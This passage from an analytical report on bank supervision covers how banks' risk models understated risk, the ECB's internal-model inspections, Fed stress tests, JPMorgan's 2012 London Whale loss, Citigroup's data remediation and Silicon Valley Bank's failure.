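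That striking difference rests on only 24 quarterly reports from banks in the yellow group. Bad trading days also tend to cluster, so a bank that has just had several can expect more even if it isn't deliberately understating its VaR. The study is more convincing as evidence that VaR estimates were least reliable when banks were short of capital than as proof that banks made them unreliable on purpose. The years with very few exceptions show that banks sometimes overstate their VaR too. The researchers suggest they may do so partly to avoid the yellow zone.

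Banks can lower VaR by changing how the model responds to recent volatility. Begley and colleagues found that when banks had little capital, their reported VaR rose less after turbulent periods. A single change of method can have a large effect on VaR. After its large trading loss in 2012, JPMorgan restated the VaR of the office responsible as $129 million using the previous year's method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012).

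American supervisors already had the data for another comparison. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks through one shared loan, and the agencies collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied 14,870 of these loans between 2010 and 2013, comparing the estimates of 15 banks with the median estimate for the same loan. Some banks' estimates were consistently high and others' were consistently low.

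The banks with the least capital tended to report the lowest risk. The gap between low-capital and high-capital banks' estimates of the probability of default was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by a third. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, whose accounts outsiders find harder to check. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some being more optimistic than others. The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. The version published in an academic journal, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reached the same main conclusions.

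The American and German results differ on where banks understated risk most. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safe companies, while Plosser and Santos found more for risky ones, yet both attribute their pattern to the shape of the same Basel formula. Both patterns could be real if, for instance, the gap is larger for risky borrowers in percentage points and larger for safe ones as a proportion. But neither pattern is strong evidence for a motive that could explain either one. The stronger evidence is that all three studies, using different banks and methods, found lower or less reliable estimates where capital was scarce.

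Two of these studies found the problem by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower, as examiners can in a horizontal review. A resident team would need the other banks' estimates to see that its own bank's were unusually low.

### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the countries that use the euro and a few others. After the financial crisis, it worried that banks' models produced different capital requirements for similar risks and were too complicated for supervisors to check from a distance. In 2016 it launched the Targeted Review of Internal Models, the closest precedent in banking for sending inspectors into companies to examine models.

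Between 2017 and 2019, inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to the ECB (2021). The investigations covered models for loans, trading, and the risk that the other party to a financial contract fails to pay. There were too many loan models to inspect them all, so the inspectors chose the most important ones. They used a common method, and during the review the ECB wrote a guide to how it interpreted the rules.

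They found a lot wrong. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, of which about 30% were severe. The results varied by type of model:

- **Loans to households and small businesses.** Two-thirds of the investigations found at least one severe problem in how the bank estimated the probability of default. Where inspectors reviewed estimates of how much the bank would lose after a default, 95% found one.
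- **Loans to larger companies and other banks.** Few of these borrowers default, so banks have little data of their own to learn from. Inspectors made at least one severe finding about the estimates in 96% of investigations.
- **Trading.** About 60% of investigations found a severe problem with how the bank calculated VaR, including VaR based on a period of market stress.

Inspectors checked the data behind every loan model they investigated, and found that some banks had weak controls over it or had not made clear who was responsible for it. They also often criticised the banks' own validators. Such problems are hard to detect in a backtest. A bank could go a year without exceptions even if nobody was responsible for checking that an overseas branch recorded defaults correctly.

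If a fault made required capital too low, the ECB set a limitation, such as a compulsory increase in an estimate, that applied until the bank fixed the fault. It issued or prepared 253 decisions after the investigations, and 74% of them contained at least one limitation. Banks had less than 12 months to carry out about a quarter of the corrections, and more than 18 months for about a third. The ECB often asked for better documentation or justification where the rules let banks design their own method, and was more likely to require a specific change where the rules were precise.

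The review raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, banks therefore needed an extra €22 billion of capital. The average bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points, which would take a bank from 14% to about 13.3%. The ECB (2021) explained that the review had found more risk than the banks had estimated.

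Few other cases in bank supervision offer such a clear measure of what inspectors found. Supervisors had already approved these models for setting capital, so earlier checks had missed or tolerated many of the problems. But the 12% figure includes model changes by the banks that the ECB approved during the investigations, as well as faults the inspectors found. Some findings also arose because the rules had been unclear, or because national supervisors had interpreted them differently before the ECB took over, so those findings do not necessarily mean that a bank had hidden anything.

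The ECB said it would build the review's methods into its regular supervision. As with the Portuguese inspections, nobody tested whether an equally thorough remote review would have found as much.

It also concluded that, despite the 5,800 findings, banks could keep using their models provided they fixed the problems. The alternative was to return to standard weights, which ignore much of what a bank knows about its borrowers. The Basel Committee's latest standards still allow models but limit their use. Banks can no longer model losses after default for some types of loan with little data, and a bank's models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

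### Stress tests with the supervisor's own models

Backtests and inspections look for faults in the bank's model. In a stress test, the supervisor can use its own models instead. It imagines a severe recession and estimates what the bank would lose, using data on the bank's loans and trades.

The American tests began in early 2009, when investors did not trust banks' accounts of their own losses. Supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies. The banks made the first estimates, which supervisors checked and adjusted using their own data and models. In May, supervisors published the results for each company. Together, the companies could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened, and ten of them needed to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. Many economists credit the test with helping to restore confidence. It's hard to know how much of that effect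 came from the estimates, because the Treasury had also promised capital to any company in the test that could not raise it elsewhere.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to stress-test the largest banks every year, and the Fed then developed models to produce the estimates itself. In the severe scenario for 2025, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed combined the scenario with detailed data from 22 banks to project their income and losses over nine quarters. It estimated that the banks would together lose more than $550 billion and that their core capital would fall from 13.4% of risk-weighted assets to 11.6%.

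Since 2020 the result has also set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. Suppose the Fed projects that a bank's core capital ratio would fall from 12% to 8.5% in the scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Adding the dividends to the 3.5-point fall gives a buffer of 4%, on top of the normal minimum of 4.5%. No bank's buffer can be less than 2.5%. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

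A bank cannot reduce its buffer by choosing a more flattering model, which removes the temptation that the three studies describe. But the Fed still relies on the bank for data, so a careless or dishonest bank could distort the result by submitting wrong figures. The Fed's models can also be wrong, and a fault in one affects every large bank at once, whereas other banks may notice a risk that a single bank overlooks.

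### The dispute over publishing the Fed's models

For years the Fed described its stress-test models only in general terms. In 2019 it began to publish more, including estimated losses on sample groups of loans, but not enough for a bank to reproduce its own result. Banks wanted to see the full models, but the Fed feared they would use them to pass the test without becoming safer.

Suppose the Fed's model assigns the same loss rate to all office loans below a certain size relative to the building's value. A bank that knows this can choose the riskiest loans in the group, which pay the most interest, without increasing its buffer. Banks exploited the fixed weights of Basel I in a similar way. Banks that know the Fed's model might also stop developing their own and copy it, so that they all miss the same risks. Evidence from backtesting suggests these worries are reasonable, because the zones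 and penalties are public and banks appear to adjust their estimates in response.

The banks reply that a formula they cannot see determines how they may use billions of dollars. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point of the buffer requires $10 billion of capital. If part of that comes from a mistake, the bank has little chance of finding it. Publishing the models would let banks and independent researchers look for errors, as the Fed expects banks' validators to do with the banks' own models. The banks also make a legal argument, similar to the one over SR 11-7, that agencies should not impose requirements without giving the public a chance to comment. In December 2024 a group of trade associations, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, sued the Fed on these grounds.

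The United States had already tried a public model with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy and guarantee many American mortgages. Their regulator published its stress test in full in 2001, and both companies kept passing it. In July 2008 the regulator still described them as adequately capitalised, but the government took them over that September. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated the model's estimates of defaults with new data, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Disclosure did not cause these faults, and outsiders were free to point them out, but a regulator that has to consult the public before changing a model may leave it unchanged for too long.

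In October 2025 the Fed proposed to give the banks most of what they wanted. It would publish its models, seek comments before making major changes to them, and seek comments on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led its supervision of banks, opposed the plan because he thought it would weaken the stress test. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, so that it could consider comments on the models before using them to set new buffers.

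The Fed released detailed documentation of the models with its proposal, so it can no longer keep their current versions secret. It can still make them harder to exploit by testing the loans and trades that banks held before it announced the scenario, and by revising the models often as new data come in. Frequent revisions would be harder under the October proposal, because the Fed would have to consult the banks before each major one.

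## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the model that understated it

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase replaced a model that was showing too much risk in a trading portfolio with one that showed about half as much. The portfolio went on to lose about $6.2 billion. The case is known as the "London Whale", after the nickname other traders gave Bruno Iksil, whose orders from JPMorgan's London office were large enough to move the market. Dozens of OCC examiners were working inside the bank at the time, and the bank had told them about the new model.

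The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee could compel the bank to hand over emails and internal reports, but it had no power to make the main London traders testify because they lived abroad, and they declined to be interviewed.

JPMorgan's task force published its findings two months earlier and gave the most detail on the model. A senior executive of the bank led the task force. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, noted that its views on chief executive Jamie Dimon matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself. The task force is more credible on the model's faults, which embarrassed the bank, than on who was to blame. The third account, the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), covers the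 New York Fed's role.

### A hedge that grew

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money went into fairly safe securities. From 2006 the office also built up a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The buyer of protection pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if the companies default.

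Suppose a bank sells five years of protection against default on $10 billion of corporate debt for 1%, or $100 million, a year. If investors become more nervous and the going rate rises to 1.2%, a new contract would earn $120 million a year. The old contract earns $20 million a year less, or roughly $100 million over its life, and the bank has to record that loss even if no company defaults.

The office at first mainly bought protection on weak companies, which would pay off in a recession, when the bank's loans would be losing money. One such bet earned about $400 million in late 2011, when the parent company of American Airlines went bankrupt. But the bank also wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and selling the portfolio would have been expensive. The traders instead sold protection on stronger companies and used the fees to help pay for the protection on weaker ones.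 They expected gains on one side to offset losses on the other, although the two sides covered different companies.

The Senate subcommittee measured the portfolio's growth by its net notional value, the amount of debt covered after subtracting protection bought from protection sold on the same terms. That value rose from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, then to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The bank had become too big a participant in some markets to leave them without pushing prices against itself, though it could never have lost anything close to $157 billion.

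The office recorded losses of $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. These figures were too low because the traders had begun to value positions at the favourable end of the range of market prices instead of the middle. By mid-March, one trader's spreadsheet showed a gap of $432 million between the two methods. The head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March, and newspapers reported on the whale's positions two weeks later. On the first trading day after those reports, the office first estimated its loss at $6 million, then raised it to about $400 million.

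According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, JPMorgan told investors on 10 May 2012 that it had lost about $2 billion since the start of the quarter. The total passed $6 billion by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General noted that the bank still earned $21.3 billion in 2012 and that the loss never threatened its solvency. A smaller bank with a similar position might have failed.

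### How the new model won approval

The bank limited its total value at risk (VaR), the loss it expected to exceed on only a small share of days, to $125 million. In mid-January the investment office's growing positions pushed the bank over this limit for several days. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million while the office prepared to change its VaR model. Staff estimated that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%.

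On 27 January 2012, a new model cut the reported value at risk (VaR) of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold half their positions. They could now take more risk without breaching their VaR limit, and they did.

The office had legitimate reasons to change the model. It thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk, and new capital rules required changes anyway. But the people who thought the old estimate was too high would also benefit from a lower one. The task force found that the quantitative analyst who built the new model worked with the traders in London and had never built a VaR model before. He also received an email urging him to keep up the pressure on the staff reviewing the new model.

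Those reviewers belonged to a separate group at the bank, so they formally had the independence that SR 11-7 had called for nine months earlier. They approved the model on 30 January, three days after the office had started using it. The office had told them that it lacked the data for a full backtest, and they accepted a limited one. They also knew that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that staff copied and pasted figures between them by hand. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. The task force thought that the pressure might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook these operational flaws.

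### Dividing by the sum

When the bank examined the model more closely after the losses, it found a mistake in one of the spreadsheets. To calculate the percentage change in a rate from one day to the next, the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided the result by the sum of the two rates. The analyst had meant to divide by their average.

If the old rate is 4 and the new rate is 6, the difference is 2 and the average is 5, so the change should be 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The spreadsheet divides by the sum instead, which gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. It halves the change for any pair of positive rates, because their sum is always twice their average. The model would therefore treat the market as half as volatile as it was.

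The task force concluded that the error probably had the effect of "muting volatility by a factor of two", but it did not attribute the whole fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million to the error. It could not determine when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, and other parts of the calculation may have offset some of it. The office had also expected the new method itself to reduce VaR substantially. Correcting the formula alone might therefore have left VaR well below the old figure.

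An error of this size should show up in a backtest within about two months. If daily results are normally distributed, a bank that understates its 99% VaR by half will have losses above it on about 12% of days, or 31 days a year instead of 2.5. At that rate, it would take about 41 trading days on average to reach the five exceptions that end the Basel green zone. Counting from 27 January, the fifth would have come around 27 March, four days after Drew stopped the trading. The reviewers could have found the mistake sooner by recalculating a few rows by hand.

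Even with a correct spreadsheet, VaR would have been a poor guide to this portfolio's risk. The $400 million loss in April was three times what even the old model had estimated. Another of the bank's models, designed to capture extreme losses over a year, came much closer to the eventual loss. Around the beginning of March, it put the portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion. The investment office's senior risk officer at the time wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage".

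### What the examiners had on paper

Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told the Senate in June 2012 that about 65 of the agency's examiners worked on site at JPMorgan. But the New York Times had reported that May that neither the OCC nor the New York Fed had stationed anyone in the investment office, in London or in New York. For that office, the examiners depended on the same kind of reports and meetings they would have used if they had worked off site.

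The Senate subcommittee reconstructed what the OCC received:

| Date | What the OCC learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Its own examination found that the investment office had not properly documented its investment policies and decisions | The OCC issued an MRA but did not make sure that the bank complied |
| January 2012 | The bank had breached its VaR limit, and a new model had cut the office's VaR by about half | The OCC did not question either |
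| Late January 2012 | At a regular meeting, the office said it planned to shrink the portfolio | The portfolio roughly tripled in the quarter |
| January to April 2012 | Risk reports showed repeated breaches of the office's other limits | Examiners did not investigate them |
| February and March 2012 | Some of the office's regular monthly reports did not arrive | The OCC did not ask for them until April |
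| April 2012 | After the newspaper stories, the bank answered questions and played down the problem | The OCC treated the matter as closed late that month |
| Early May 2012 | The bank told the OCC about the scale of the losses | It told investors within a week |

One of those other limits restricted how much the portfolio could lose if the price of default protection moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office exceeded it by more than 100% in January, about 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April, breaches that should have been particularly hard to miss. Between January and April, the office breached its various limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Staff may come to ignore breaches that happen so often, but an examiner did not need to understand credit derivatives to ask why the bank had a limit that its traders exceeded tenfold.

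After the OCC issued an MRA in December 2010, Drew called its examiner-in-charge and, by his account, "sternly" discussed the findings with him for 45 minutes. She argued that senior managers already knew what her office was doing and that it had little need for more limits or reports. The subcommittee also heard that JPMorgan executives had once shouted at examiners and called them stupid. The OCC's team seems to have become used to a bank that resisted its requests, and to have stopped pressing, which is a different problem from examiners growing too fond of bankers.

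### Why the examiners did not intervene

There is strong evidence that the bank withheld information. JPMorgan did not tell the OCC about the portfolio's growth in 2011, and the subcommittee found no document given to the OCC before January 2012 that mentioned the portfolio by name. The OCC received results for the investment office as a whole, in which a few hundred million dollars could go unnoticed among much larger holdings. The traders also valued their positions too favourably, so the loss figures were already wrong when they left the office. Yet on 13 April the bank's chief financial officer told investors that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators".

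It is harder to establish whether anyone meant to deceive the examiners. JPMorgan admitted mistakes but said its senior managers had acted in good faith. In 2013 prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding losses, but they dropped the charges in 2017 because they no longer believed they could rely on Iksil's testimony. Some of the reports may have been missing because of carelessness, which the OCC could have corrected by asking for them.

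**The OCC did not act on information it had.** The evidence for this is at least as strong, and it does more damage to the case for resident examiners. The January notices showed that an office had breached its limit and then adopted a model that made the breach disappear. At the end of that month, the portfolio had recorded about $100 million in losses, less than 2% of the eventual total. An examiner could have asked for the approval papers, which would have revealed the manual spreadsheets and the limited backtest. She might not have found the faulty formula, but she would have had good reason to ask the bank to keep using the old model until someone had checked the new one.

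The examiners had a partial excuse. JPMorgan had $2.4 trillion in assets and produced far more reports than 65 people could study, and the investment office had a reputation for caution. But the OCC had chosen to rely on the bank's limits to direct its attention, so it needed someone to read the reports of breaches.

**Two agencies divided supervision of the bank.** According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, the New York Fed planned a review of the investment office's trading for 2008 and an examination of its governance and risk management for 2010. In between, a Federal Reserve team conducting a horizontal examination recommended a full examination of the office. The New York Fed carried out none of these three reviews. It had too few staff and more urgent work, its controls over planning were weak, and it lost much of its knowledge of the office when it reorganised its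 JPMorgan team in 2011.

The New York Fed also did not discuss the planned work with the OCC, although the Fed's guidance called for it to do so. The OCC examined the office in 2010, the same year the New York Fed had planned to, and found fault with the same general area. The two agencies had related doubts about the office but never compared them. They also disagreed about how the Fed examined the subsidiary that ended up holding the losing trades. The subsidiary was a type of company for international business that the Fed is supposed to examine every year.

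Divided authority is still the least convincing candidate for the main cause. The inspector general's staff would not predict that the missing examinations would have found the faults behind the loss, and the trading strategy changed greatly after 2010. The OCC had full authority over the national bank where the traders worked, and it received the January notices. A call from the New York Fed might have made the OCC's examiners read those notices with more suspicion, but they could have questioned the bank without the Fed's permission.

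### Changes at the bank and its supervisors

JPMorgan returned to the old VaR model in May 2012. It replaced the investment office's leaders, moved most of the remaining derivatives to its investment bank and gave the office more than 200 new or revised risk limits. It also strengthened its model review group, which now had to check that staff met the conditions attached to a model's approval.

The OCC investigated its own supervision as well as the bank. It lowered its rating of the bank's management and sent JPMorgan six letters containing 20 MRAs. In January 2013 the OCC and the Fed issued consent orders, and JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the required actions matched what its own reviews had recommended. That September, the OCC, the Fed, the SEC and the British regulator fined JPMorgan a total of about $920 million.

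In 2014 the OCC adopted enforceable standards for risk management at large banks. They required banks, among other things, to set out when and how they would tell the OCC about a breach of their risk limits. This requirement would help with a bank that otherwise wouldn't report a breach, but JPMorgan had reported its VaR breach in January 2012 without such a rule.

The Fed's changes dealt more directly with its own failures. Its senior officials began to coordinate priorities with the OCC in 2013. The Fed's Office of Inspector General recommended that supervisors record why they dropped a planned examination and who approved the decision, and that the New York Fed consider hiring more people who understood market risk and models. The Fed and the New York Fed said they welcomed the recommendations but disputed some of the findings behind them.

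## Known weaknesses left uncorrected at Citigroup and Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors of Citigroup and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) found serious weaknesses and told the banks in writing to correct them, whereas the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan never followed up the warnings they received. Citigroup has still not finished repairing its data, six years after its supervisors ordered it to do so. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, including some about the risks that caused its failure.

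### What bad data does to a bank

A sound risk calculation can still give the wrong answer if the bank's data are wrong. Suppose an airline owes a large bank $500 million: $300 million in loans, $120 million under derivatives contracts and $80 million on aircraft leases. The bank's limit for any one airline is $400 million. The three departments responsible keep their records in separate systems, and two of them have entered the airline under the names of its subsidiaries. The bank's risk report therefore shows only the $300 million in loans, and nobody realises the bank is over its limit.

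The same error passes into the bank's loss forecasts and required capital. A validator who checks only the formulas will find nothing wrong with them. To catch the error, someone has to trace the figure back through every system and manual adjustment to the original contracts.

In 2008 many banks found that they could not quickly add up what they stood to lose if another large firm failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee issued 14 principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239, of which 11 are for banks and three are for supervisors. Under the principles, a bank should be able to produce accurate and complete totals of its risks, mostly automatically, and break them down by borrower, business or region. It should be able to do this quickly in a crisis, and its board is responsible for ensuring that it can.

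The largest global banks had until January 2016 to comply. When the Committee reported on their progress in November 2023, only 2 of the 31 banks fully met all the principles, and there was no principle that every bank fully met. Full compliance is a demanding standard, so a bank that fell short might still produce reliable figures most of the time. But most of these banks were almost eight years late. The work is slow because many large banks have inherited incompatible systems from mergers, and its main benefit is fewer mistakes, which brings in no revenue. The Committee cannot fine banks, so enforcement was up to national supervisors.

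### Citigroup's six years of repairs

In August 2020 Citigroup meant to pay interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but mistakenly sent them about $900 million. Three people had approved the transaction. Staff had made the payment manually, according to Banking Dive, and the bank blamed "human error".

Two months later the OCC fined the bank $400 million and issued a consent order, and the Fed issued its own order. The OCC had found deficiencies in data governance, risk management and internal controls that amounted to unsafe or unsound practices, according to Reg Report's *Comptroller terminates six enforcement actions, including one against Citibank* (2025). Portfolio's *Hat év vesszőfutásának vethet véget a Citigroup* (2026), a Hungarian news article, traces all of this to the Revlon payment, but Banking Dive describes the payment as only part of the reason for the order.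 Banking Dive's account seems more likely, because the OCC called the bank's failures long-standing and the Fed said Citigroup had not corrected problems the Fed had already pointed out.

The OCC told Citigroup to redesign its data systems so that staff would enter and adjust fewer figures by hand. JPMorgan's faulty VaR model had depended on people copying numbers between spreadsheets, and Citigroup had a similar weakness across much of the bank.

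A Fed examination in 2023 found that Citigroup had still not made enough progress, Banking Exchange reported. In July 2024 the OCC and the Fed fined the bank almost $136 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025). The OCC also amended its order to require the bank to submit a process for reviewing whether it was putting enough resources into fixing the problems. Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, accepted that progress had been too slow in some areas, including data.

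The fines were small compared with the cost of the work. *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis*, a Reuters report by Bautzer and Anand, puts the bank's spending on its "transformation" at $3.3 billion in 2025 alone. The 2024 fines came to about 4% of that, so a bank that faced only fines might have found it cheaper to keep paying them. The orders gave Citigroup stronger reasons to finish. According to Portfolio, supervisors review any plan to expand, such as opening branches or buying a wealth manager, much more strictly while the orders last. Investors are also waiting for the orders to end. But the Fed never capped Citigroup's growth, although it had capped Wells Fargo's, and the bank kept operating throughout with data that its supervisors considered inadequate.

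In December 2025 the OCC removed the 2024 amendment. According to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*, the agency no longer thought the amendment necessary for the bank's safety or legal compliance. Citi (2025) said that most of its repair programmes were at or near their targets. The original order remained in place in October 2026, when Reuters reported Fraser's estimate that the bank had done about 90% of the required work. Citigroup planned to send its supervisors an internal audit of the repairs by the end of the year or in early 2027. The OCC and the Fed must then both agree to lift the orders, which also requires a vote by the Fed's governors.

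The 90% is the bank's own figure, and the remaining work may be among the hardest. According to Portfolio, Citigroup's internal auditors rejected one version of the bank's evidence that it could trace aggregated accounts back to their sources in the summer of 2026. The auditors' willingness to delay a project their chief executive badly wanted to finish is a good sign. But the rejection also means that, ten years after the deadline in the Basel principles, the bank was still trying to prove it knew where some of its totals came from.

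### How Silicon Valley Bank removed a warning

SVB's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money raised in a boom, and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. It invested much of the money in long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. These bonds carried almost no risk of default, but a bond that pays a fixed 2% loses value when new bonds pay 4%.

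Banks measure interest-rate risk in two main ways. One is to estimate how a change in rates would affect net interest income (the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays), usually over the next year. The other is to estimate the effect on the economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. When rates rise, net interest income can increase while EVE falls, because the bank earns more on its floating-rate loans but its long-term bonds lose far more value than the extra income is worth.

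The EVE calculation uses the duration of a bank's assets and liabilities, a measure in years of how sensitive their values are to interest rates. If rates rise by one percentage point, a bond with a duration of four years loses about 4% of its value. For assets A and liabilities L with durations D_A and D_L, the change in EVE is approximately −(D_A × A − D_L × L) × the change in rates.

A bank has to judge the duration of its deposits, because customers can withdraw their money at any time. If they leave it in the bank for years at a low rate, the bank saves on funding while market rates are high, which offsets part of the loss on its bonds. The longer the bank assumes its customers will stay, the larger the offset it estimates.

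Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds with a duration of four years, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of equity. The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates under two assumptions about the deposits.

| | Deposit duration of 1 year | Deposit duration of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of the bonds | $4.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Offset from the deposits | $0.92 billion | $2.76 billion |
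| Fall in EVE | $3.08 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Fall as a share of equity | 39% | 16% |

If the bank's limit is 25% of its equity, changing the assumption from one year to three ends the breach, even though the bank still has the same bonds and customers. If the one-year assumption is right and rates rise by three points, the bank loses about $9.2 billion, which is more than its equity.

SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. SVB had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk, measured by economic value of equity (EVE), on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Fed found no evidence that the full board did. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept covered only the effect of a gradual fall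 in rates on net interest income.

The bank based the longer duration on a consultant's study and its own analysis. Many of its deposits had arrived recently, so it had little evidence of how long they would stay when rates rose. Its start-up customers were also unusual because they spend their deposits when they cannot raise money from investors. Between March and July, SVB removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates because it had become more worried about falling rates.

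Rates kept rising, customers withdrew money or moved it to accounts that paid interest, and the EVE measure breached its limits again. On 24 February 2023, two weeks before it collapsed, SVB published an annual report without the EVE figures. It had disclosed them voluntarily for a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*, and it gave no reason for leaving them out.

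SVB treated its liquidity model similarly. From July 2022 a Fed rule required it to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of the withdrawals projected in its own stress test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. In October it changed its assumptions about unused credit lines and about payments made during the day, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. The reviewers could not establish why SVB's managers made these changes, which came soon after the August shortfall and helped to reduce it.

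The stress test also assumed that many customers who left in a crisis would do so after the first 30 days. Counting their withdrawals within that period could have increased the projected 30-day outflow by as much as $27 billion.

At JPMorgan, a new model containing a spreadsheet error had made a breach disappear. SVB could do the same without an error, by changing an assumption that nobody could prove wrong at the time.

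### Thirty-one findings and a two-day run

The Fed had ample warning about Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). In late 2021 an internal Fed report noted that SVB was breaching its limits on economic value of equity (EVE), according to the *Additional Topics* chapter of the Federal Reserve's review. In June 2022, Fed analysts listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital, and every bank ranked above it was smaller.

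SVB told its supervisors about the new deposit assumption in January 2022, three months before adopting it, and in April it showed them its own list of weaknesses in how it measured interest-rate risk. The supervisors recorded no concerns and did not change their plans for the year. In a 2026 paper on bank supervision, Tarullo harshly criticized the supervisors' failure to respond when SVB changed its models instead of its practices, writing that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine."

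SVB's weaknesses went uncorrected partly because the San Francisco Fed had supervised it as a smaller regional bank until 2021. One examiner would review its interest-rate risk and bond portfolio, and sometimes its liquidity and models too, in two or three weeks. The hours scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that this style of supervision had not evolved with the bank's risks.

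Examiners noticed in 2020 and 2021 that SVB did not backtest its interest-rate models or test how much the results depended on its assumptions. SR 11-7, then in force, called for such checks. But the examiners raised the problems only as written advice or spoken observations, which SVB had no duty to act on.

In 2021 SVB moved into the Fed's programme for larger banks, and the Fed's team supervising it grew from about 8 people to 20. In November 2021 the new team issued six findings on liquidity, including one that SVB's stress test used unsuitable assumptions about deposits. In May 2022 it issued three urgent findings that the board, the risk managers and the internal auditors were not doing their jobs effectively. In November 2022 it found that SVB's interest-rate model was unreliable, because it had predicted rising income while income fell. When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings, about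 three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review.

The team was much slower to use its powers. It considered lowering SVB's ratings in late 2021 but wanted more evidence, partly because the previous team had given the bank satisfactory ratings only a few months before. It downgraded the bank in August 2022. Even an informal action, a memorandum of understanding, took the Fed more than seven months to prepare, and SVB failed before receiving it. The reviewers thought supervisors could have sought an enforcement action in May 2022 to limit the bank's risks while it fixed its problems.

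On 14 February 2023, Fed staff briefed the Board on the dangers of rising rates and used SVB as an example. In slides that the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, they calculated that SVB's unrealised losses on its bonds had reached 110% of its capital by the previous September. The capital rules for a bank like SVB did not count such losses until it sold the bonds, so its official capital ratios still looked healthy.

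On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the industry, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and SVB expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, which together made up about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. Regulators closed SVB on 10 March.

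Better supervision could not have saved SVB once the run began. By the autumn of 2022 it probably could not have done so without new capital, because correcting the model would not have recovered the losses on the bonds. The best chance was in early 2022, before the Fed's largest rate increases. If supervisors had rejected the new deposit assumption, the bank would still have been in breach of its EVE limit, and they could have pressed it to keep its hedges or sell some bonds at a smaller loss.

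### Rival explanations of the failure

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the April 2023 review. In his cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), he first blamed SVB's managers and directors, but added that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The reviewers described a culture of consensus in which supervisors kept collecting evidence when they already had enough to act. Regional supervisors had authority to change most ratings themselves, but usually sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington.

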